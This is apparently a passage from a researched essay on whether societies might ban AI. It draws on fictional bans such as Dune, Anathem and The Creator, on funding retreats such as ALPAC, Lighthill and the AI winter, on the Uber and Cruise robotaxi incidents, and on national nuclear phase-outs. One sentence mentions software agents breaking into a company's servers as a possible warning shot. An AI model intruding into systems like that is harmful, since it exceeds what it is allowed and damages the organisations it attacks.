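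McBryde, citing a report in the *Guardian*, writes that Moreno-Gama called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to *Dune*, on the chat service Discord. He had also taken part in online forums and been in contact with PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, and Stop AI, which wants a permanent end to it. Both groups distanced themselves from the attack and stressed that they advocate non-violence.

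The username is weak evidence of a motive, especially if the defence is right about his mental state. It shows that he knew and liked the phrase, but not that a novel persuaded him to attack anyone. McBryde calls the attack the first blow in the Butlerian Jihad, which overstates the importance of one man's alleged crime. Herbert's Jihad was a mass movement, whereas the organised opponents of AI publicly disowned this violence. The attack probably made their work harder, because they now had to convince people that banning AI did not mean attacking the people who build it.

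### The encyclical that commentators called a jihad

Six weeks later, on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It was his first encyclical, a letter that sets out the Catholic Church's position on a subject. McBryde describes users of Instagram and X announcing that the Pope had finally declared the Butlerian Jihad. Futurism made much the same claim in its headline, *The Pope Just Low Key Declared Holy War on Artificial Intelligence*. By then the term needed no explanation in some circles, and ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* refers in passing to "Butlerian jihadists" among the people posting opinions of the letter.

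The Pope wrote that AI must be "disarmed", and explained in a separate statement that he had chosen a strong term to attract attention. He meant that AI should be prevented from "dominating humanity" and freed from monopoly control, so that people could discuss and debate it. In the same letter, he calls AI a "valuable tool" and an environment in which people are already immersed. He also asks for it to be "welcoming and accessible", which suggests that he does not want it banned.

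Leo also differs from people who fear a rival intelligence in his view of machine minds. He denies that AI systems have experiences, feel joy or pain, or understand love and responsibility from within. This removes Hoel's reason for a taboo, since a system with no inner life cannot be the abomination Hoel had in mind. Leo objects to what people do with AI, and condemns its use to justify war, the energy and water that data centres consume, and the "new digital slaveries" of the workers who label data and moderate content.

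This is fairly close to what Mohiam tells Paul about people with machines enslaving other people, but Leo does not call for a ban, as Herbert's rebels did. He wants to change who controls AI and what they use it for. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the letter and called for AI's builders to collaborate with people who can see what they cannot "from inside".

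## Later fictional bans, and why people imagine them

Samuel Butler and Frank Herbert both imagined societies that gave up a class of machines for centuries. In *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, by contrast, mobs attack learning itself, and in *Anathem* the authorities confine researchers behind walls. The government in *Star Trek: Picard* bans androids for fourteen years. In *The Creator*, one bloc of countries bans AI and bombs another for keeping it.

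### A Canticle for Leibowitz: mobs against learning

Walter M. Miller Jr. took part in the bombing of the monastery at Monte Cassino in the Second World War, and his 1959 novel is about monks who preserve books after a nuclear war destroys twentieth-century civilisation. The survivors blame the scientists and engineers, and EBSCO's *A Canticle for Leibowitz by Walter M. Miller* describes how the survivors hunt these experts down and burn all the books they can find. Shmoop's *Simplification Symbol* quotes a passage in which the mobs also kill rulers, technicians and teachers. The mobs call this the Simplification and proudly call themselves Simpletons, and before long anyone who can read is in danger.

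This is the broadest prohibition in any of these stories, and thinking machines disappear only because everything else does. Mobs enforce it without any law. An electrical engineer named Leibowitz founds a religious order whose members smuggle books to safety or memorise them. A mob hangs and burns him, but for centuries his monks copy papers they don't understand. One spends fifteen years on a decorated copy of a blueprint.

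The Simplification also ends without a repeal. The first nuclear war puts people off science for centuries, but the hatred fades, and by 3174 a monk has built a treadmill-driven generator that powers an arc lamp. By 3781 two superpowers have starships and nuclear weapons, and they destroy each other's cities in another nuclear war.

Miller makes the revenge believable, but the war in his novel also destroyed the police, courts and armies that might have protected the scientists. A country whose government survived an AI disaster would still have those institutions.

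### Anathem: researchers behind walls

In Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* (2008), scholars called the avout live in walled communities on the planet Arbre. The communities date from a worldwide catastrophe thousands of years earlier. Their walls protect knowledge from the public, as Miller's monks do, but they also protect the public from people who know too much. Depending on their vows, the avout may meet outsiders once every 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 years. They own little more than a robe, a cord and a sphere.

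The rules became stricter when research behind the walls alarmed people outside. In the chronology of Stephenson's *Anathem*, the avout made advances in manipulating genes between 320 and 360. Outsiders then sacked their communities for six years. In 367 a council banned the genetic work, took computers away from the avout and created an Inquisition to enforce the new rules. A separate caste, the Ita, looks after the computers.

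Ordinary people outside go on using computers. The rule separates the people most likely to invent something dangerous from the tools they would need. It lasts more than three thousand years, probably because it has permanent inspectors and the public gives up almost nothing. People who break it can still be expelled, as a scholar named Orolo is for using a video camera to watch an alien spaceship.

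The spaceship also ends the arrangement. The government needs the avout's help to deal with the ship, so it lets them out, and afterwards it accepts them as an equal power and revises many of the restrictions. It could turn to them only because it had kept them alive and educated, which also meant that the danger it feared had never gone away.

### Picard and The Creator: blame in the wrong place

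In the first season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), android workers at a shipyard on Mars suddenly attack, killing more than 92,000 people and destroying a fleet meant to evacuate the Romulans, whose sun is about to explode. The Federation, the union of planets that includes Earth, then bans synthetic people. Scientists may still do theoretical research on them, and talking holograms still help to run starships, so the ban depends more on an artificial body than on an artificial mind. Enforcement is weak in outlying areas, and one leading scientist builds androids on a remote planet.

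The androids' apparent rebellion was sabotage by a secret group of Romulans, who believed that artificial life would destroy everyone and wanted to provoke a ban. One of them had become Starfleet's head of security. The Federation lifts the ban once this comes out. The discovery clears the androids of blame, but it hardly shows that building them is safe, since an enemy had turned them into weapons. A government that bases a ban on a single incident may find the ban hard to defend if investigators later change their minds about the cause, even when other good reasons for it remain.

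Gareth Edwards's film *The Creator* (2023) begins with a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles. The American government blames AI, and Western countries ban it. New Asia, a bloc on the other side of the Pacific, continues to live with robots. The United States tries to enforce its ban there with a huge flying weapons platform that bombs the places where AI is made. By the end, the heroes have destroyed the platform, so the United States can no longer enforce the ban in New Asia, but Edwards doesn't show the West changing its law.

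One of the robots claims that a human coding error caused the explosion and that the government used AI as a scapegoat. American troops also send walking, talking robot bombs into battle, much as Erewhon's anti-machinists used the latest weapons in their war on machinery. Most of Edwards's robots are gentle, which makes the ban look worse. But whether or not the robots are gentle, a bloc that gives up AI must either accept that its rivals have it or find some way to stop them.

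In both stories the ban depends on the public believing, rightly or not, that machines were to blame, and it begins before anyone has established that they were. This makes the second step of the usual story, in which people blame the technology, somewhat easier than if they waited for proof.

### Keeping human beings in the story

Some of these bans exist mainly because writers need them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the name "Singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable future millions of years away, but now it seemed to be coming soon. In notes he added in 2003, he admitted that writers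 had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or keeping them away from the plot.

A ban on thinking machines is a good plot device because it explains why people thousands of years from now still fly the ships and make the decisions. Vinge used a different device in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) lists the novel under a future in which computer hardware and software have stopped improving, so nobody has to forbid thinking machines.

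The magazine editor John W. Campbell Jr. once rejected a proposed story by Vinge about a person with superhuman intelligence because he thought nobody could write it. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls this silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a writer can describe a rocket without being able to build one, but has to think of the clever things a character does to outwit everybody. Writers can avoid this problem by showing such a mind from outside, though it then usually makes a poor hero.

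Filmmakers have a further reason to prefer human characters. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* reports on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others. It notes that films and television need bodies on screen, that storytelling favours human dramas, and that a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. A ban meets these needs because it leaves human characters in charge and gives them something to fight about.

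None of this bears on whether a real ban is likely. Vinge himself thought a ban would fail even if every government were in "deadly fear" of superhuman machines because, like the Mechanize founders, he expected others to build whatever one country gave up. He gave no historical cases, and his argument assumes that no agreement could restrain the competitors.

### Fears that make a ban attractive

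Readers find these stories convincing because they already worry about thinking machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. The hope of a much longer life is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of freedom from work with the fear of becoming redundant. The hope that AI will satisfy people's desires is paired with the fear that they will stop needing one another, and the hope that it will give them power over others with the fear that it will turn against them. In each pair, the difference between the hope and the fear is whether humans are in control.

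In a lecture on the same subject, Dihal argued that the two are hard to separate because a machine needs humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and those qualities would also let it choose not to. If she is right, engineers can't remove the dangerous part and keep the useful one, so a complete ban looks more sensible than it would for most products. But her argument is about imagined machines, and a real chess program can beat any human player without being able to refuse to play.

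Dependence on a machine is frightening even if the machine never disobeys. In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", people worship the vast automatic system they live in and can't survive without, and then it breaks down. Butler's professor of hypothetics feared the same kind of dependence. A ban would end it, but spare parts, or enough people who can still do the work by hand, might also remove the danger.

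Fear of whoever owns the machines is harder to find in Cave and Dihal's four pairs, because they describe power over others as a hope, though the people subject to that power would plainly fear it. Mohiam expresses this fear in *Dune*, and it played a large part in the dispute over genetically modified crops. According to the Royal Society's account, those crops became "a lightning rod" for worries about globalisation, corporate control and the legacy of colonialism. The Royal Society warns that such worries can draw attention away from a technology's own risks. That distinction seems hasty, because who controls a powerful technology is one of its risks. Even so, breaking up the companies might satisfy people with this fear as well as a ban would.

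Others object to artificial minds regardless of who owns them or how well they behave. Medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste were rumoured to have made a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories usually end with the head being destroyed, sometimes by a terrified layman, and the Royal Society takes the moral to be that mortals should not have divine power. Erik Hoel appealed to a similar feeling when he called for a taboo on machine minds.

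This objection can also count against enforcing a ban, because if it may be wrong to make a machine with a mind, it may also be wrong to destroy one. In *Picard* and *The Creator*, the androids and robots have feelings, so the people enforcing the bans become persecutors. Anyone who defends a ban by saying that AI could be conscious has to explain what should happen to the systems that already exist.

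### The hope that a disaster will teach caution

Imagining a ban can also be hopeful, because it suggests that people could survive a terrible accident and become wiser. The history of nuclear power gives this hope a little support. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought fear of the technology had partly helped, because it led the people who worked on it to make safety part of their culture. But this is a recollection by people close to the debate, and the engineers it describes became more careful and kept building reactors.

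The four stories are even less reassuring. Miller's survivors learn to hate books, and their descendants build nuclear weapons again. The governments in *Picard* and *The Creator* draw lessons that may be false. Only Arbre's authorities revise their rules in response to repeated trouble, and they do so after mobs have destroyed the places where the research happened.

### What fiction is worth as evidence

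Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave the best-known warning against reasoning from such stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). People often responded to his subject by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He explained that this was a mistake even when nobody believed the film, because they still treated it as "an illustrative historical case", as if the events had happened on some other planet.

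His first reason is that a good story and a good forecast have different requirements. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. That might be likelier than a heroic victory over robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. An author also has to choose a single course of events and fill it with details, each of which makes the story less probable but usually more convincing.

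Yudkowsky also thought that a film makes people consider one possibility before they have any reason to single it out. He measured evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Finding the right one among 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four are left, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach that shortlist. Someone who begins by asking whether there will be a Butlerian Jihad has singled it out without that evidence, and may never consider duller outcomes such as stricter licences, a government monopoly or insurers who refuse to cover AI companies.

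Novelists can make a ban last as long as the plot needs, so fictional bans don't show whether real ones would succeed or collapse, however many novels depict them.

Stories are still useful for working out consequences, as long as nobody treats them as a record of what usually happens. A reader can check a story's reasoning even though its setting is invented. *Anathem* raises the question of who would keep the forbidden skills in case they were needed, and *The Creator* raises the question of what a country would do about neighbours who refused to join its ban. A real government would face both questions if it imposed a ban, however likely or unlikely that is.

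Stories may also affect those chances. Cave and Dihal argue that ideas about AI can influence how people develop and regulate it, even when the ideas have little to do with the technology. The Royal Society agrees and suggests that policymakers may absorb the stories themselves or respond to a public that has absorbed them. This is plausible, but the Society's workshops collected expert opinion, mostly about the English-speaking West, and did not measure whether stories had affected any law. Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools, as in the *Astro Boy* comics, so a story that makes a ban seem natural in one country may not do so in another.

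Fiction has contributed most clearly to political language. Isaac Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex" names the fear that a creation will rise up against its maker, and people who want to stop AI use "Butlerian Jihad" as a similar shorthand. Pictures can be just as influential. The Royal Society found that British newspapers most often illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator. Readers who expect a robot soldier may be slow to recognise software agents breaking into a company's servers as a warning shot.

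## Earlier retreats from AI: research funding cuts and withdrawn robotaxis

Governments and companies have given up on AI projects several times since the 1960s, usually because the results disappointed their funders. But Uber and General Motors gave up building robotaxis after their cars had killed or injured someone, which is closer to the stories in which a civilisation abandons AI after a disaster.

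### The committee on machine translation

In the 1950s, American military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they paid researchers to make computers translate Russian. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 Russian sentences into English. As Hutchins explains in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, the team had chosen the sentences carefully, and the program had only 250 words and six rules of grammar. The demonstration still impressed the government enough to start large-scale funding.

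Ordinary text proved much harder. In 1960 the researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that this pen must be an enclosure, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need a vast encyclopedia to work that out.

By 1964 the agencies wanted advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as useful output that no human had edited, and found that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text. In one test, people reading raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people reading human translations.

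Editing improved the output but eliminated the savings. The Air Force spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on edited machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation. The committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which had no requests for full-time translators. Even a good program would have replaced only a small, badly paid workforce. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended spending on aids for human translators and on basic research into language.

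### What happened to the money

The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure for American translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because much of the money had probably gone on computer equipment. According to Slocum (1985), in *A Survey of Machine Translation*, the government was funding only three translation projects by 1973 and none by late 1975.

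Pierce had not wanted such a broad retreat. After some readers feared that the report would also end research on language, he asked for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, which uses computers to study language. The government had spent an average of $2 million a year on machine translation. But the agencies acted only on the committee's criticism, and spending on long-term research in computational linguistics fell (Slocum 1985).

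The report still gets more of the blame than it deserves. The University of Washington and the University of Michigan had already ended their projects in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard stopped in 1964 and MIT in 1965. But Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Some researchers had also lost confidence in the existing methods. Victor Yngve, who ran the MIT project, told the committee that machine translation served no useful purpose without editing. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought the committee's conclusion was not strictly justified, but called the cuts timely because researchers had largely exhausted the available methods.

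The report probably sped up a decline that had already begun and made it last longer. Winfred Lehmann, who led the Texas project, complains in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the National Science Foundation paid no further attention to machine translation until 1985.

Meanwhile, people kept using translation programs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used Georgetown's system until at least 1979, because its scientists preferred a poor translation to a slow one or none. Peter Toma, who had worked at Georgetown, started a company and developed Systran, which the US Air Force installed in 1970. The European Communities bought a version in 1976, and that year a system from the University of Montreal began translating Canadian weather forecasts. ALPAC had considered only the American government's need to read Russian, but Canada and Europe had to publish in several languages and couldn't find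 enough translators.

From about 1989, a group at the American company IBM revived research on machine translation by using French and English records of the Canadian parliament to calculate which words were likely to correspond, without any rules of grammar. Almost half the phrases the program translated either matched the official version or were acceptable alternatives, which surprised most researchers. The federal government's long absence from the field had not stopped a private firm from resuming the work once it had a better idea and enough text.

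### Lighthill's report on AI

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain. To help decide on requests for AI funding, it asked James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to review the field. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The council published it in 1973 with several replies.

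Lighthill saw real benefits in practical work on automation and in using computers to study the brain, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes. He was far more dismissive of the ambitious research meant to connect the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

One of Lighthill's reasons was the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program tries to prove a theorem by testing every sequence of steps, with ten choices at each step. There are a million sequences of six steps and ten million of seven, so a computer ten times as fast gets only one step further in the same time. He concluded that more powerful computers would not solve this problem.

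Lighthill did praise SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that answered typed questions about a simulated table of toy blocks, but he added that "one swallow does not make a summer". Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program had never worked reliably. Other researchers rejected Lighthill's way of dividing up the field. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote that if anyone took this division seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

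The report was also less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. But Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he may have sincerely held the view the council wanted to hear.

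Popular histories also blame Lighthill for a decline in AI outside Britain from 1974 to 1980. Haigh doubts that it happened. The Association for Computing Machinery's special-interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster growth than in the association as a whole. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered. American laboratories had a more direct problem in 1973, when Congress, worried about military influence over universities, prohibited the military agency DARPA, then called ARPA, from funding work not directly related to military needs.

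Official opinion in Britain changed within a decade. In 1973, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham wrote that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In 1982, he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading the staff and facilities for AI at Edinburgh.

### Strategic Computing and the AI winter

The retreat at the end of the 1980s was much larger. Such a period, when funding and interest fall sharply because results have disappointed, is called an AI winter. Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, used the phrase in 1984 when he warned a conference that excessive expectations could end in disaster. It alludes to the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

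The excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used one to work out the parts for each customer's order, and claimed that this and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who pioneered such systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested heavily.

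DARPA launched its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. In their history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised Congress military applications and chose a self-driving vehicle as one test. It assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, the assumption Lighthill had questioned.

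Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed and federal budget cuts reduced the programme further. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and then moved its computing research towards fast numerical calculation. The agency had stopped believing that the programme could deliver on its promises, so this case from Maas's list was not restraint in the strict sense.

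Businesses were losing faith for similar reasons. They had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, but then needed new specialists to maintain the systems' rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, which few companies could afford. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, had also begun as a disputed academic idea, but firms found them useful and Oracle grew rich selling them. The comparison suggests that customers dropped expert systems because they were expensive and difficult to run, not because they objected to machines that imitated experts.

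Publications in English mentioned AI less than a third as often in 2010 as at the peak. This drop exaggerates the decline in research, because people working on neural networks, which learn from examples, called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. Their methods led to the revival of the 2010s. The winter was also not worldwide. In South Korea, funding for AI and publications about it rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

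Even research on self-driving vehicles recovered. Carnegie Mellon University had done some of it with DARPA's money, and that work continued after the agency dropped its own vehicle. In 2004 DARPA began holding driverless car races with large cash prizes. Google hired engineers from the competing teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. Uber later recruited dozens of researchers from Carnegie Mellon for a rival project.

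### Uber: a death, then a sale

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she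 was going. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The board nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. The contributing factors it cited were Uber's inadequate safety culture and poor supervision of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The public could therefore blame several people and institutions besides the technology.

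Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but not those of its competitors. Before the end of the year, Waymo started a paid robotaxi service in Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December.

Uber kept its self-driving unit for almost three years after the crash. In December 2020 it handed the unit over to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora in return for a larger stake. By then the pandemic had badly damaged Uber's taxi business, and the company was shedding expensive projects to become profitable. The crash had delayed the work and hurt Uber's reputation, but the timing suggests that financial pressure mattered at least as much.

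Uber had given up building self-driving cars, but in 2025 it began offering Waymo's robotaxis through its app in Austin and Atlanta. Aurora began carrying freight in self-driving trucks in Texas the same year.

### Cruise: an injury and a misleading account

Cruise, controlled by General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a woman there and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. The software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the car dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

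On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe for the public to use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department also said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials over a bad internet connection and had not told them what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators.

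Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors submitting a false report about the accident and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the considerable time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It moved the engineering work to driver-assistance systems for its own cars. The accident had certainly contributed, since Cruise lost a year in which it could have been carrying passengers. But the growing competition GM cited suggests that the public had not rejected robotaxis.

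### One company quits and another grows

Cruise's main competitor was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. California had suspended only Cruise, so Waymo kept operating on the same streets. By its own count, Waymo provided more than 4 million rides in 2024 and 15 million in 2025. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and announced $16 billion in new investment.

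A company or funder can give up on a technology while the field survives. ALPAC influenced American agencies but had no power over Canada's translation budget. California officials could take away Cruise's permits, but General Motors could not make Waymo stop. The same limit applies to the pauses that individual AI laboratories announced in 2026. Ending a field requires stopping everyone who is able and willing to continue, or making the work unattractive to all of them.

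Retreating from AI was easier when it had fewer supporters. Haigh attributes the field's early vulnerability to its dependence on a few laboratories, expensive computers and government sponsors, and above all to its failure to produce anything with clear commercial potential. A few companies dominate frontier AI today, and their computers are even more expensive, but they have paying customers and private investors, so a critical report to one government would do them much less damage.

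The robotaxi cases are weaker evidence about what would follow a catastrophe. Each accident harmed one pedestrian, and in each case a human driver or operator shared the blame. Officials could also identify failings specific to one company, which made it reasonable to let the others continue. California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses every driverless car in the state, so it could have halted Waymo as well. It might do so if an accident killed many people or exposed a fault shared by every company's cars.

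## Nuclear power: accidents, national bans and reversals

Nuclear power is the closest real parallel to the story in which a disaster turns people against a technology. Reactors supplied electricity in many countries, and after accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 some of those countries gave them up while others kept building. Each country made its own choice because governments had failed in the 1940s to agree on international control of atomic energy. Comparing those choices helps show how much the accidents themselves influenced them.

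### Three accidents

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and investigators traced no deaths to the accident. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread over much of Europe. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from several thousand to tens of thousands.

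In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns and hydrogen explosions at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from the radiation, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from none to a few hundred, and the evacuation killed many more people than the radiation did.

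Countries' responses did not closely match the severity of the accidents. Ukraine suffered the worst of the three, yet it ran Chernobyl's undamaged reactors until 2000. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later, during an energy shortage. According to AI Impacts, nuclear power supplies over 40% of Ukraine's electricity. Germany, by contrast, decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

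### Italy: two referendums

Italy had four reactors when Chernobyl exploded. In 1987 it held a referendum on three technical questions about nuclear power, none of which asked voters to abolish it. The anti-nuclear side won between 70% and 80% of the vote on each. Politicians took this as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole, and by 1990 all four plants had shut.

A government elected in 2008 called that decision a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion, and planned new reactors. Opponents had already secured a referendum when the Fukushima accident happened. Three months later, 94% of voters rejected the plan. On the same ballot, people voted on whether ministers should be able to postpone their own criminal trials. That privilege mattered mainly to the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, so some people had another reason to turn out.

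Italy gave up its nuclear plants but continued to use nuclear electricity. Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, describes the country as one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' reactors.

### Germany: a three-month pause that became a ban

German opposition to nuclear power began in the 1970s with local protests, notably at Wyhl in the south-west, and grew into a movement that helped found the Green Party. Chernobyl's fallout reached much of the country and gave the movement a national audience. But the last new German reactor started up in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Policy changed only when the Greens entered government with the Social Democrats in 1998. Over the next two years, the coalition banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by 2022.

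A centre-right coalition under Angela Merkel took office in 2009 and postponed the closure of Germany's last nuclear reactors from 2022 into the 2030s. About 250,000 people protested in the days and weeks after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, according to Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. Merkel's government suspended the extensions for three months and took eight older reactors offline for testing. Before the end of March, the Greens had won the leadership of a German state for the first time, in Baden-Württemberg. By the end of May, the government had returned to the 2022 deadline, and the eight reactors never restarted. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

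Nuclear power supplied roughly a quarter of German electricity before 2011. Giving it up was restraint in the strict sense, because the reactors worked and their owners wanted to keep them. Jarvis and colleagues report that a German reactor could produce an extra megawatt-hour for about $10, when the average wholesale price in 2010 was about $70. In 2021 the state agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

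### The United States: rising costs and no ban

The United States still gets about 20% of its electricity from reactors, and the federal government has never banned new ones. But Americans have completed only two reactors that they started building after 1978. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and their construction began in 2013.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* examines the common argument that safety rules adopted after the accident made reactors too expensive to compete. The dates don't fit this argument very well. The run of successful construction starts ended the year before the accident, and costs had been climbing since about 1970. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The later rules probably account for some of that increase, since these plants were unfinished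 in 1979. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging because builders had to redo finished work.

Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California as early as 1964, but the movement that grew from such campaigns never won a national ban. It may not have needed one, because regulation could make reactors unaffordable. AI Impacts can't tell whether activists deliberately used regulation for this purpose or whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission simply had no reason to care if anyone built reactors.

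The accident did affect public opinion. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants before it and about 30% opposed it. The paper argues that the public then successfully demanded laws to reduce the risk. Those laws were about running reactors more safely. The American case is therefore one of abandoning new construction, and the accident was only partly responsible.

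### France: too many reactors to give up

France committed itself to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973, when the government announced a huge construction programme without a debate in parliament. Large protests against it achieved much less than those in Germany. By the time of Chernobyl, reactors supplied most of the country's electricity, and they still supply 70%, according to ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025).

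Even France wavered on nuclear power after Fukushima. In 2015 its parliament voted to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half, and in 2020 the state-owned power company closed two reactors. Parliament dropped the target in 2023, when the government was already planning to build new reactors.

State support kept the industry alive through serious failures. Areva, the state-owned company behind France's newest reactor design, effectively collapsed as a business in 2016 and 2017. *The Nuclear Energy Race* argues that repeating one design saves builders money only if they have a long series of orders, which only strong state backing can provide. An American utility that lost as much on a reactor would have had little reason to order another.

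### Why the same accident led to different decisions

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The idea comes from John Kingdon's account of policy change, in which a government acts when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide. *After Disaster*, by Thomas Birkland, who did much of the research on how disasters act as focusing events, contrasts Three Mile Island with the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska. The spill did visible damage, and Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stalled for fourteen years. Three Mile Island produced fewer concrete results because it left little visible damage and both sides of the nuclear debate had already made up their minds.

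Visible damage doesn't explain Germany's response to Fukushima in 2011, since the accident did no visible damage there and German politics was at least as polarised over nuclear power as American politics had been. Germany differed from the United States in having a complete plan ready. Officials and companies had already worked out which reactors would close and when, so Merkel could adopt her opponents' timetable. Italian opponents of nuclear power had likewise arranged their second referendum before the accident. Birkland and Schwaeble's *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019) allows for this variation, since it describes focusing events as working differently at different times and in different policy fields. That is sensible but makes the theory hard to test, because someone can nearly always explain afterwards why a particular disaster did or did not matter.

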